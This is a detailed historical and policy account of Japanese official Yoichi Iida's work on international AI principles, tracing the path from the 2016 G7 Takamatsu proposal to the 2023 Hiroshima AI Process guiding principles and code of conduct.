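# Yoichi Iida and Japan's Negotiation of the G7 Hiroshima AI Process

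## Iida's work on AI rules at the G7, G20 and OECD, 2016 to 2022

Yoichi Iida (飯田陽一) is a Japanese civil servant who has spent most of his career on international telecommunications and digital policy. In 2023 he chaired the G7 working group that negotiated the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have since published accounts of how they apply the code, and dozens of governments outside the G7 have declared support for the process. Some of the groundwork dated from 2016, when Japan began asking other governments to discuss common rules for AI and Iida also chaired the officials' talks.

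### How the G7 and the OECD reach agreements

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty and no permanent staff. One member holds the presidency each year, hosts the meetings and largely sets the agenda. Japan held it in 2016 and again in 2023. Ministers for a particular field often meet some weeks before the leaders, so that the summit can draw on their conclusions. In 2026, under France's presidency, the digital ministers adopted a declaration in Paris on 29 May, a little over two weeks before the summit in Evian, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

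Ministers have only a day or two together, so officials settle most of the wording beforehand in working groups, and the country holding the presidency supplies the chair. The chair decides the order of business, circulates drafts, suggests compromise wording and judges when a text is ready to go to ministers. The chair cannot outvote anyone, because the G7 works by consensus, and a draft has no standing until ministers or leaders adopt it. The same limit applies in the G20, the wider forum of large economies that includes China, India and Russia. Iida (2025) recounts in *AIを含むデジタル分野のガバナンス議論の状況*, a set of slides on digital governance talks, that South Africa could only issue a statement in its own name as chair in September 2025, because the United States and others objected to a ministerial declaration on digital matters.

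The G7 and G20 have no staff of their own, so they rely on the OECD for analysis. The OECD, founded in 1961 and based in Paris, has 38 member countries, most of them rich. Its Council makes the final decisions. Committees of national officials work under the Council, each with its own mandate and chair, and a permanent Secretariat does the research and drafts the papers. The Digital Policy Committee, for example, approved the text of OECD (2025), and the Secretariat prepared it for publication.

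These bodies' agreements on AI are soft law, meaning guidelines and commitments that carry no legal penalty. A regulator can fine a company that breaks a binding law such as the EU AI Act, while a company that ignores a G7 principle risks embarrassment and perhaps some pressure from governments and customers. Officials who favour soft law point out that governments can agree it without new legislation and revise it as the technology changes. But in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from around the world, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) noted the suspicion that companies take part in such exercises partly to escape regulation altogether.

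### From the posts ministry to Takamatsu

Iida graduated in economics from Tokyo University in 1988 and joined the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications the same year. The ministry seconded him to the OECD Secretariat from 1991 to 1993, where he worked in the division for information, computer and communications policy. He served at the Japanese embassy in Germany from 1998 to 2001, then returned to international telecommunications and digital policy in Tokyo at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which had absorbed the posts ministry. The dates come from *Yoichi Iida*, Asia Tech x Singapore's speaker profile for a May 2025 conference.

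Iida has said that his time in Paris left him hoping to return one day as Japan's delegate to the OECD committee in the same field. He later chaired that committee. It dates from 1982, according to the OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2021). It was first called the Committee for Information, Computer and Communications Policy, became the Committee on Digital Economy Policy in 2014, and is now the Digital Policy Committee.

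When Japan took the G7 presidency in 2016, it revived the meeting of ministers for information and communication technology (ICT), which the G7 had not held for 21 years. Iida chaired the working group that prepared the meeting. According to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) profile *Yoichi Iida*, his group suggested that governments begin talks on principles for AI and worked on the ministers' declaration, which covered the movement of information between countries.

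On 15 April, The Japan Times (2016) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government would put forward eight principles for AI research and development and call for deeper discussions involving bodies such as the OECD. Sanae Takaichi, then the communications minister, did so on 29 April in Takamatsu, Kagawa Prefecture. The principles, which Japan distributed as a tentative text, included human control over AI networks and respect for human dignity and privacy. According to Tsuchiya (2018), in *Towards AI Network Society*, a presentation from MIC, Japan proposed that the G7 take the lead in international discussions, with a view to AI guidelines as "a non-regulatory and non-binding international framework".

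Japanese accounts differ on how much the other governments accepted. The Japan Times (2016) reported from the meeting that Takaichi told reporters she had general support for further discussion. By January 2017 she was making a stronger claim, writing in a piece for the ITU Association of Japan (2017) that the principles themselves had been accepted after international discussion.

The narrower version has better support. Takaichi said at the closing press conference that the G7 should work with the OECD and other organisations to develop AI principles, according to the transcript from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *G7 ICT Ministers’ Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016). She described the principles as work still to be done. She also listed guidelines for AI research among the things Japan would work on itself. The British, European, Italian,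 American and German representatives spoke after her about the free flow of data, the Internet of Things and the goal of bringing another 1.5 billion people online, but none of them mentioned AI.

So Japan secured an agreement to talk. This had some value in April 2016, when very few governments or companies had published AI principles. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, 88 per cent appeared after 2016. The OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, Andrew Wyckoff, also attended as an observer, according to the ministry's *G7 ICT Ministers’ Meeting*. According to the sources, Iida chaired the preparatory group, but they do not include the name of whoever drafted the eight principles.

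### The draft guidelines of 2017

MIC did its own drafting through the Conference toward AI Network Society, an advisory body it set up in 2016. The Conference's experts came from industry and academia, and government agencies attended as observers. In July 2017 the Conference produced its Draft AI R&D Guidelines for use in international forums such as the G7 and OECD. The draft listed nine principles, up from eight: collaboration, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability.

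The draft set few firm requirements for developers. Under transparency, they should "pay attention to" whether people can verify a system's inputs and outputs and explain its judgements. Under safety, they should take into consideration that a system will not harm users or third parties through actuators or other devices. Under collaboration, they should pay attention to whether AI systems can connect and work together, which the draft called interconnectivity and interoperability. In the 2023 G7 talks, "interoperability" instead meant the compatibility of different countries' rules.

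The five "basic philosophies" that accompanied the principles explain their mild wording. They called for a human-centred society, a balance between the benefits and risks of AI networks, neutrality between technologies and no excessive burden on developers. Countries were to share the guidelines as "non-binding soft law", along with examples of good practice, and to keep revising them. According to Tsuchiya, Japan took the guidelines abroad because services that use AI would cross borders over networks, so a purely national discussion would miss part of the problem.

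### The OECD and G20 principles of 2019

Italy held the next G7 presidency, and ministers meeting in Turin in September 2017 endorsed a vision of "human-centric" AI. In an annex to their declaration, they credited the Takamatsu meeting with starting the debate and cited MIC's guidelines as an example of the work that followed. A month later MIC and the OECD held a two-day conference on AI in Paris. G7 leaders adopted a common vision for AI under Canada's presidency in 2018. In May of that year an expert group under the OECD's digital committee started work on AI principles. Japan also continued to write its own texts, including MIC's draft principles on the use of AI in August 2018 and the Cabinet Office's principles for a human-centric AI society in March 2019. Iida's timeline presents these as inputs to the international work.

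The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, the first AI principles agreed between governments. One of their two halves sets out five values that everyone involved with AI should respect. The left-hand column below gives the values as summarised in Iida (2024), *Japan’s Efforts toward Global Governance of AI*, and the right-hand column gives the nearest headings in the Japanese draft of 2017.

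| OECD value (2019) | Nearest principles in MIC's draft (2017) |
|---|---|
| Benefit people and planet | None; the draft's aim of a human-centred society comes closest |
| Human rights, values and fairness | Ethics, privacy |
| Transparent and explainable | Transparency |
| Robust, secure and safe | Safety, security, controllability |
| Accountable | Accountability |

The other half gives governments recommendations on AI research and development; data, computing power and technology; the policy and regulatory environment; jobs and skills; and international cooperation and measurement.

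The OECD principles overlap considerably with the Japanese draft, but this is weak evidence of Japanese authorship. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues examined, and privacy in 47, so the OECD's experts could have found these ideas in many other documents. The differences are more informative. The OECD values include fairness, which appeared in 68 of the documents, but the Japanese draft has no separate heading for it. None of the five OECD principles corresponds directly to Japan's principles of collaboration and user assistance. MIC wrote its draft for developers, while the OECD wrote for governments and for everyone who builds or uses AI.

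Japan's strongest claim is therefore that it helped set the agenda. Ken Sakamura, a computer scientist at Toyo University, gives the same account from outside the ministry in *Recommendations for the G7 Hiroshima Summit* (2023). He traces the OECD and G20 principles back to the Takamatsu proposal and the international discussions that followed it. Shorter accounts tend to overstate Japan's role. The summary in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI an Oecd Toolkit* (2025), a record of a session that Iida moderated, says that Japan proposed the OECD AI Principles in 2016, although they did not exist until 2019. Iida's own slides more carefully describe Japan as having raised the need for international discussion.

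Iida's most direct role in 2019 was at the G20, where Japan held the presidency. He chaired the Digital Economy Task Force, the officials' group that prepared language for the digital ministers and for the leaders' summit in Osaka. The task force started from the OECD's AI principles, which had been finished only weeks earlier, and in June the G20 agreed its own AI Principles based on them. The difficulty was that China, India, Russia and several other G20 countries do not belong to the OECD and had not agreed to its principles as members. Iida's conference profile for Asia Tech x Singapore says he "led the discussion" towards adoption. Such profiles usually rely on information from the speakers, and the decision belonged to ministers and leaders, but his chairmanship is not in doubt. The task force also handled "data free flow with trust", Japan's proposal for moving data across borders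 while protecting privacy and security.

### Offices at the OECD and GPAI

The OECD's digital committee had already written the AI Principles when it elected Iida chair in November 2019. He took up the post in January 2020. He says that he and the Secretariat send papers out early, collect members' comments and look for wording that everyone can accept. Before the full committee meets, they try out the options on the Bureau, a small group of committee members that helps steer its work, and speak separately to any government that has raised concerns. The Secretariat provides the analysis, and each delegation answers to its own government. Iida has advised other chairs to stay neutral and set aside their own government's position, which cannot always be easy for an official whose ministry has been promoting AI guidelines since 2016.

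In his first years, the committee's AI work was mostly about putting the 2019 principles into practice. It published reports on national AI policies and on tools for trustworthy AI, and a framework for classifying AI systems so that policymakers could assess their risks. It also created a working party on AI governance, due to start in 2022.

His other international post was at GPAI, which a group of governments launched in June 2020 to run joint projects on AI. GPAI held its 2022 summit in Tokyo, and in July 2024 it and the OECD combined their AI work. GPAI's profile of Iida lists him as co-chair of its Steering Committee but gives no years. The profile mentions his OECD chairmanship, so it dates from 2020 or later. It also calls him Deputy Director-General for G7/G20 Relations at MIC, but by June 2024 his title was Assistant Vice Minister for International Affairs. He most likely held the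 GPAI post at some point between 2020 and June 2024.

By May 2025 Iida was Special Policy Adviser to the Minister. Slides from November 2025 list him as an adviser to MIC, chair of the OECD committee and chair of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, the countries that support the process. The slides are the latest dated evidence that he chaired the OECD committee, and it is unconfirmed whether he still did in December 2026. He certainly chaired it throughout 2023, so during the Hiroshima talks he chaired both the G7 working group and the OECD committee responsible for much of the digital policy work the G7 relied on.

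## How the G7 talks turned from regulation to generative AI, January to early October 2023

When Japan took over the G7 presidency in January 2023, Iida's first aim was to narrow the gap between members that wanted to regulate AI by law and members that preferred guidelines. Generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content, became the main topic only in the spring. Iida explained this change in a session he moderated on 8 October 2023 at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto, a UN forum where governments, companies and civil society groups discuss internet policy. Digital Watch's *Multi-stakeholder Discussion on issues about Generative AI* (2023) includes an automatic transcript of the session. Iida was speaking in public as the chair of talks that were still under way, so he may well have understated the disagreements.

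### Binding law or guidelines

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law was still in progress in August 2023, according to *EU の AI 規制の進捗と今後の見通し* (2023), a report from the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation. France, Germany and Italy belong to the EU, so the Act would apply in three of the seven G7 countries. Iida said that Japan, the United States and other members relied on soft law, "at least at the time". The transcript has "software approach" where he almost certainly said "soft-law approach". Slides from MIC (総務省) showed the same contrast, with guidelines and voluntary commitments on one side, the AI Act on the other and interoperability between them.

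Iida told the Kyoto audience that he had wanted to keep the group moving in the same policy direction. He therefore encouraged European officials to acknowledge the importance of an open, enabling environment for innovation, based on soft law. He based his argument on their own explanation that the AI Act would regulate only high-risk systems and treat a few uses as unacceptable, while most AI would reach the market unregulated. If so, the two sides wanted much the same thing for most AI products.

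Iida's argument has some merit, but the share of AI products that a law covers was only part of the disagreement. The Act singles out the systems that European lawmakers consider most dangerous, and his argument did not settle whether those systems needed binding rules.

He said it had been "a little bit difficult" to reach agreement while the Europeans were discussing a binding law among themselves. He did not say which wording they had refused, or which governments had objected. One likely reason for the difficulty is that European officials could hardly endorse soft law at the G7 while their own institutions were negotiating a binding one. The group gave up on a common approach to regulation and agreed instead that interoperability between the different approaches was important.

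### What each side kept at Takasaki

Iida argued for interoperability on the grounds that companies need to be able to predict what each country's rules will require. For example, a developer might use one risk assessment both to satisfy European regulators and to show that it follows Japanese guidelines. For that to work, the two sets of rules need similar definitions and methods but not the same legal force.

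The digital ministers adopted this position in Takasaki, Gunma Prefecture, on 30 April. Their declaration, G7 (2023), stressed interoperability between AI governance frameworks while recognising that approaches and policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". This let the EU continue with its law without obliging Japan or the United States to pass one. The ministers also wanted policies to take account of the context in which people use AI, including geographic and sectoral differences, which gave each member a further reason to set its own policy.

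Iida got some of the language he had asked for. The ministers wanted "risk-based and forward-looking" policies and rules, so that the technology would keep "an open and enabling environment". The first phrase fits the design of the AI Act, and the second is close to what Iida had urged on the Europeans. Neither side had conceded much, although press coverage could easily make this look like a European win. Reuters' *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say* (2023), for example, put only the first phrase in its headline. The ministers presented the sentence as a restatement of existing views, and elsewhere in the declaration they credited the OECD AI Principles of 2019 with guidance on an open and enabling environment. They also left out Iida's link between that environment and soft law, which mattered most to the dispute.

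An annex, G7 (2023), set out the practical measures. Members would encourage companies and others to help write international technical standards and to adopt them. They would hold a workshop or roundtable on risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes, and work with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO on ways to measure whether AI is trustworthy. They also wanted more developing countries to adopt the OECD AI Principles. The members set no deadlines, and none promised to accept another's assessments or certificates.

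The annex has a narrower title in English than in Japanese. The English title describes a plan for interoperability "between Tools for Trustworthy AI", such as standards and audits. The Japanese title, as given in 総務省's *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023), a MIC slide deck, refers to the global interoperability of AI governance as a whole. The English title is closer to the contents. A Yomiuri report carried by The Washington Post also described the aim as aligning international standards for technology and risk assessment, a more modest goal than making laws compatible.

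So the Takasaki compromise set the dispute aside. In May the leaders repeated that approaches "may vary", according to Ukrinform's *G7 calls to adopt international technical standards for artificial intelligence*, which cited Reuters. In September the ministers again left each jurisdiction to choose between legal frameworks, voluntary commitments and other instruments. This was still useful to Iida as chair, because the group could now discuss what AI companies ought to do without first deciding whether anyone should force them to.

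Other people's remarks are broadly consistent with his account. Daisuke Hayashi of the World Bank, which took part in G7 discussions on digital development for the first time in 2023, said at the Kyoto session that consensus within the G7 was difficult to reach, and he expected it to be harder still with more countries. But the two camps may not have been as far apart by October as they had been in the spring. According to CADE's *Reflections on AI governance at IGF 2023*, Seth Center of the US State Department discussed both law and voluntary frameworks as ways to hold AI developers accountable, and acknowledged that people were sceptical of voluntary frameworks. Sumability's *EU and Japan Find Common Ground on AI Regulation*, an automatic summary of a press report, says a European Commission official saw a lot of convergence with Japan. None of these people described what happened inside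 the working group that spring, so Iida's account is the only evidence of who argued what.

The Takasaki declaration also gives some support to a modest version of Japan's claims about its role in 2016. The ministers wrote that the G7 had started an international discussion on AI principles that year, which "helped pave the way" for the OECD AI Principles. The other members endorsed this account in 2023, though under Japan's presidency.

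### Generative AI and the leaders' mandate

OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, but Iida recalled that generative AI came up in the G7 talks "all of a sudden", probably in mid-March or even April. By then the officials had only weeks to finish the ministers' text. The Japan Times (2023) reported from Takasaki that ministers wanted to speed up discussions on the responsible use and governance of the technology. They gave generative AI one of the declaration's 59 paragraphs. They planned further G7 discussions, with the OECD analysing the effects of policy and GPAI running practical projects.

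The leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May and turned this plan into a formal instruction. They told the relevant ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process through a G7 working group, "in an inclusive manner" and in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI. According to Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), they suggested five topics:

- governance
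- the protection of intellectual property, including copyright
- transparency
- foreign information manipulation, including disinformation
- responsible use of the technology

The ministers had listed the same five topics in the same order three weeks earlier. The leaders added a name, more authority and a deadline, but the agenda came from the text officials had prepared for Takasaki.

The deadline was ambiguous. The leaders asked ministers to establish the process "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year", which could mean that the talks had to start by then or finish by then. Ukrinform, citing Reuters, took it as the deadline for setting up the forum. The Japanese Cabinet Office took the stricter view. It wrote in its summary of the leaders' session, 内閣府 (2023), that ministers would discuss generative AI promptly and report their results within the year, and Japan worked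 to that timetable.

### The summer meetings and the OECD survey

MIC set up the working group on 30 May together with Japan's Digital Agency and its economy ministry. The members were the national representatives who had prepared the AI part of the Takasaki meeting, according to 上河辺 (2023), *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, a report for JIPDEC, a Japanese foundation that works on data and information policy. Iida therefore started the new talks with much the same people who had just spent months on the interoperability compromise. He was still chair of the G7 Digital and Tech working group, according to IGF (2024), which lists him in that role for 2023.

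Accounts differ on when and how often the group met. Komiya (2023), in *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week*, reported for Reuters that officials would first meet on 30 May. 上河辺 dates the first meeting to 31 May and the second to 5 July. In October, Iida spoke of "dozens" of online meetings since June. His figure could be right if most of them took place after early July, or if he was also counting smaller drafting sessions.

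In June Japan sent the other members a questionnaire on the risks and opportunities of generative AI. It asked the OECD to analyse the answers, and the Secretariat wrote its report in July and August. The first chapter used OECD data to trace the development of generative AI, and the second presented the governments' answers. All the respondents named disinformation and the manipulation of opinion as a risk, according to 上河辺, and most named infringement of intellectual property and threats to privacy. Later that year Canada's privacy commissioner listed these risks in the same order in testimony to members of parliament, published by openparliament.ca, and put exaggerated bias and discrimination fourth. The governments also hoped generative AI would raise productivity, increase innovation and entrepreneurship, improve healthcare and help with the climate crisis.

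The survey helped the chair see where members already agreed, but it is weak evidence about the risks. Only G7 members answered, and their answers followed an agenda their leaders had already set, since disinformation, intellectual property and transparency were all on the Hiroshima list. The main additions were privacy, fairness, and security and safety. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) called the results "a snapshot in time" that reflected trends in the first half of 2023.

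It is also hard to tell what Japan answered. The government's AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts, met ministers and officials on 26 June to discuss the Hiroshima process. The papers included an outline of the questionnaire and Japan's draft answers, but 内閣府's *第3回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), the Cabinet Office's summary of the meeting, marks them as not for publication.

### The ten elements of September

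The ministers met online on 7 September to approve the results so far. The meeting lasted one hour, with communications minister Takeaki Matsumoto in the chair, according to a one-page Japanese government summary. The working group had presumably settled almost all of the text in advance. In their statement, G7 (2023), the ministers set out ten elements that principles for developers of advanced AI systems could include. Developers would:

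1. take safety measures and consider risks to society before releasing a system
2. try to find and reduce vulnerabilities after release
3. publish what their models can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate
4. share information responsibly with other developers, governments, civil society and academics
5. write and disclose plans for managing risk, including privacy and AI governance policies
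6. invest in security, including cybersecurity and safeguards against threats from insiders
7. develop and use watermarks or other techniques that let people recognise AI-generated content
8. give priority to research and investment that reduces societal, environmental and safety risks
9. give priority to building AI that helps with major problems such as climate change, global health and education
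10. help to develop international technical standards and bring their work into line with them

The list was still an outline, and the ministers did not say how capable a system had to be for the elements to apply, what would count as an appropriate safety measure, or who would check compliance. Access Partnership's *Japan’s plan for the G7 AI Hiroshima Process* (2023), a consultancy's note on the Japanese government's published timetable, had expected the September report to contain a draft code of conduct. The ministers instead produced the ten elements and a commitment to write the code. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (2023) accordingly calls these mid-term results. Iida said in Kyoto that his group was still adding detail to the ten points and was working on both high-level principles and a code that would explain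 how to carry them out.

The elements address some of the risks named in the survey more fully than others. Watermarking responds directly to disinformation, the risk that every respondent had named, and several elements deal with safety and security. Privacy appears only as one of the policies that developers should disclose, and no element covers intellectual property, which most governments had named as a risk. The ministers said that they would continue to consider copyright and data protection as part of the principles, but gave no reason for the delay. Wording that suited every member may have been harder to find on these subjects because both already fall under national laws, and any duty on copyright would affect what material companies can use to train their models.

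At least one element, the ninth, resembles a commitment that American companies had already made. Melinda Claybaugh of Meta told the Kyoto session about voluntary commitments that her company, Microsoft and others had signed at the White House in July. One of them was to invest in research on solutions to society's problems. Companies that had already made such promises would find it easier to accept them from the G7.

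The ministers recognised that developers, deployers and users all share responsibility for the risks of AI, but they put developers first because the technology was improving so quickly. They left the principles for deployment and use until later. Iida likewise said in Kyoto that the working group considered the development stage the most urgent, and would turn to service providers, deployers and end users in the second half of its work.

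This order made sense for risks that a developer can reduce before release, such as weak security or a lack of information about a model's limits. It worked less well for disinformation, the governments' most common worry. A developer can add a watermark, but someone else decides to write and spread the false story. The September elements placed no duties on that person or on the service that carries the story.

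### The replies in Kyoto

Iida explained in Kyoto why the G7 was talking so much about risk. He argued that people will not be comfortable using a technology if they know that its dangers remain, however large the benefits. He wanted governments to deal with the risks so that people would use AI to improve society and the economy. MIC had made a similar argument in its 2017 draft guidelines.

He also said that the G7 was a small group, that everyone in the working group recognised the need to talk to partners outside it, and that the session was one of the very first steps. Ministers had already invited India, Indonesia and Ukraine as guests to their digital policy meeting in Takasaki earlier that year. But the session came a month after the ministers had endorsed the ten elements, and the G7 finished its texts for developers later in October, so people outside the G7 could still influence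 the details but had little time to change the outline.

Amrita Choudhury, who represented an Indian civil society organisation and not the Indian government, agreed with much of Japan's approach, preferring guidelines and shared good practice to restrictions that might hold back small companies in emerging economies. But Choudhury objected to who had taken part in the talks, and welcomed the idea of a wider Hiroshima dialogue because the G7 "remains an exclusive club of seven countries" at a time when power was shifting to others. Choudhury added that systems designed in richer countries often fail elsewhere because the data do not reflect local people and conditions. Iida replied that the G7 had never tried to be an exclusive club and was always looking for partners.

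Luciano Mazza de Andrade of Brazil's foreign ministry praised Japan's leadership but had a similar concern about data. He said that AI models are trained mainly on English-language material and that developing countries would need to adapt them to local needs. These countries would also need investment, skills and working institutions before they could benefit much. None of the ten elements dealt directly with those needs, although the ninth called for developers to prioritize problems such as health and education.

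He also questioned whether the G7 was the right place to lead. With so many separate initiatives under way, he feared that policies would become incoherent, and he wanted to build momentum at the United Nations, where all countries have a seat. Iida agreed that avoiding fragmentation was very important but did not take up the UN suggestion. He said instead that he had high hopes for Brazil's 2024 G20 presidency.

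## What the G7 agreed in October and December 2023

On 13 October 2023, five days after the Kyoto session, the European Commission published a draft of the guiding principles for comment. It had eleven items, one more than the September list, and the new item covered personal data and copyright. The G7 leaders welcomed a revised version and the code of conduct on 30 October. On 1 December the digital ministers added principles for everyone who builds or uses advanced AI.

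### From ten elements to eleven principles

The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023) was firmer than the September list in several places. In September, developers were only to "endeavor to" find and reduce vulnerabilities after release. The draft dropped those words and also covered incidents and patterns of misuse. It extended risk work from the period before release to the whole life of a system, and included testing by independent outsiders. But it weakened one duty, since developers had been expected to align their work with international technical standards and would now adopt them only "where appropriate".

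The Commission's survey ran for a week, until 20 October. Respondents could score each principle from one to five, suggest missing ones and choose who should monitor developers, with "no monitoring" among the options. The form completed by EY (2023), an accounting and consulting group, is public. Japan's Cabinet Office ran its own consultation from 24 October to 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles*. The leaders approved the text before that consultation closed, so late comments could affect only the December package or a future revision.

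Among the respondents, SIIA (2023), an American software industry association, asked the US government to limit the principles to models more powerful than the current industry frontier. It also wanted more caution about watermarks, because existing tools could not reliably identify AI-written text, and opposed any wording on copyright that might prejudge court cases over training data. EY, which sells assurance services, wanted clear definitions and independent certification for riskier uses. *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, which Davies wrote for the civil society group Connected by Data, proposed a further principle on involving affected communities in the oversight of AI.

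The G7 made several changes before the end of the month:

| Subject | Draft, 13 October | Final principles, 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Advanced AI systems, such as foundation models and generative AI | "The most advanced" AI systems, including the most advanced models of those kinds |
| What to avoid | Systems that violate human rights, undermine democratic values or pose substantial risks | Developing or deploying systems "in a way that" undermines democratic values or poses substantial risks, including to human rights |
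| Marking AI content | Watermarks or other techniques | The same, "where technically feasible" |
| Provenance data | Leave out user information | Need not include user information |
| Training data | "Data input controls and audits" | "Data input measures and protections for personal data and intellectual property" |

Most of these changes made the text easier for developers to accept, and some resemble SIIA's requests. But SIIA wrote only six days before the leaders' statement, and American officials may already have held the same views. The G7 did not adopt SIIA's frontier wording, EY's definitions or Davies's extra principle. The change on training data went further than the new title suggests. In the draft, organisations "should commit" to safeguards on personal data and copyrighted material, particularly before and during training, but in the final code the G7 only "encouraged" them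 to put safeguards in place.

The drafters seem to have worked in a hurry. The final text of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* still contains a promise to write a code of conduct, although the G7 published the code on the same day.

### What developers should do under the code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats the eleven principles almost word for word and lists actions under each. Three items concern risk management. Developers should test a system before release and watch for misuse afterwards, for example by offering prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses. They should also publish their risk management policies, keep them up to date and train staff to follow them.

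Two more items deal with disclosure. Developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, covering the system's safety evaluations, its limitations, its effects on things like discrimination and privacy, and the results of attempts to break it. They should also share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards with each other and, where appropriate, with public authorities. The G7 added that this reporting should protect intellectual property, which gives companies a reason to withhold some of the information.

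One of the more concrete items, on security, covers model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. Developers should store the weights in a secure environment, limit who has access and have a programme to detect insider threats. On content provenance, developers should attach data to content identifying the service or model that produced it, and try to offer tools that let people check whether content came from their system.

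Three more items cover research, socially useful AI and technical standards. Developers should give priority to safety research and to systems that help with climate change, health and education, but the G7 did not suggest how much money or effort would be enough. It had dropped the word "environmental" from September's research element, though the code's detailed text still mentions environmental and climate impacts. The last item, on data, covers privacy, copyright and the quality of training data. Suggested measures include tests to ensure that a system does not reveal confidential information.

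### Testing a model under the first item

The first principle is that developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They should use internal and independent external testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm. They should also try to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can later work out how a problem arose.

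In the code, the G7 added when and where to test: in secure environments and at several points, particularly before release. Developers should document the measures and keep the technical documentation current. The code also lists risks that they should consider "as appropriate":

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- dangers to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure
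- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of law, including privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is good at writing software. To follow the code, it would ask its own staff and outside specialists to test whether the model can find and exploit flaws in other people's systems. It would record the results, add safeguards, test again before release and monitor the model afterwards. Under the disclosure item, it would publish details of the evaluations.

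The company would still make most of the important decisions. It could choose the outside testers, how long they had and how much of the system they saw. It could decide that self-replication was not a relevant risk for this model. Most importantly, the code doesn't define a passing result. Under the code, testing should ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", and organisations should not deploy systems in ways that pose substantial ones, but the company would judge what counts as unreasonable or substantial. Two companies could get the same test results, make opposite decisions about release and both reasonably claim to have followed the code.

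### Voluntary, with room for different laws

The G7 described the code as "voluntary guidance". Governments did not commit to making it law, and developers face no penalty for not adopting it, as *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation* (2025) also points out. Existing law still applies, and the last item's instruction to comply with "applicable legal frameworks" is a reminder of duties that companies already have.

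In their statement of 30 October (G7, 2023), the leaders called on developers to commit to the code but did not say how. Some companies simply announced their support. Inflection AI, in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, praised the code for building on the White House commitments of July and extending them beyond the United States. Almost two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that companies had still not signed on to the G7 code the way they had signed on to some national commitments.

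Both October texts include the interoperability compromise from Takasaki, stating that "different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches" to implementation. The drafters left out September's list of possible instruments and favoured neither law nor guidelines. The G7 also asked organisations to act "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". European officials could read this as describing the AI Act, while Japan and the United States could read it as including further guidelines.

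The European Commission told survey respondents that the principles would have "no impact" on the AI Act or the negotiations over it. On the day the leaders approved the texts, its *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) described the code as an international complement to the Act's binding rules. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AI guidelines issued by the Southeast Asian group ASEAN likewise leave its members' own laws in place.

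This wording made agreement possible but achieved only part of what Iida wanted from interoperability. The code gives companies a common list of tasks, but they cannot tell from it whether a risk assessment that satisfies one government will satisfy another.

### The December package

The digital ministers met online on 1 December and endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. It has four parts, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers’ Meeting* (2023) and the ministers' own statement, G7 (2023):

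1. the OECD's report on generative AI, based on the summer survey
2. the guiding principles, now extended to all AI actors
3. the code of conduct for developers
4. joint projects with the OECD, GPAI, UNESCO and others

The OECD report and the code were already public. The main joint project was the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI, meant to test ideas for countering disinformation.

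The working group had postponed guidance for deployers and users until after the code. The resulting text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, is about two pages long. The ministers applied the existing eleven principles to everyone involved with advanced AI "when and as relevant and appropriate", and recognised that only developers can carry out some of them. For example, a hospital that uses a chatbot to draft letters cannot protect the weights of another company's model, but it can report failures to the supplier.

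This extended the principles less than it might seem, because the October version was already supposed to apply to all AI actors where applicable. SIIA had complained that it was unclear which duties fell on whom. In December the ministers still did not specify which duties applied to each role, but they made clear that users of open-source advanced AI are not exempt.

They also added a twelfth principle, on the "trustworthy and responsible use" of advanced AI. Under it, people and organisations should improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, that of others, including their understanding of how AI can worsen disinformation. They should also share information about new risks and vulnerabilities. The principle partly fills the gap on disinformation in the September elements. But its detailed guidance is about learning and cooperation, and only the words "responsible use" apply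 directly to someone who uses AI to deceive.

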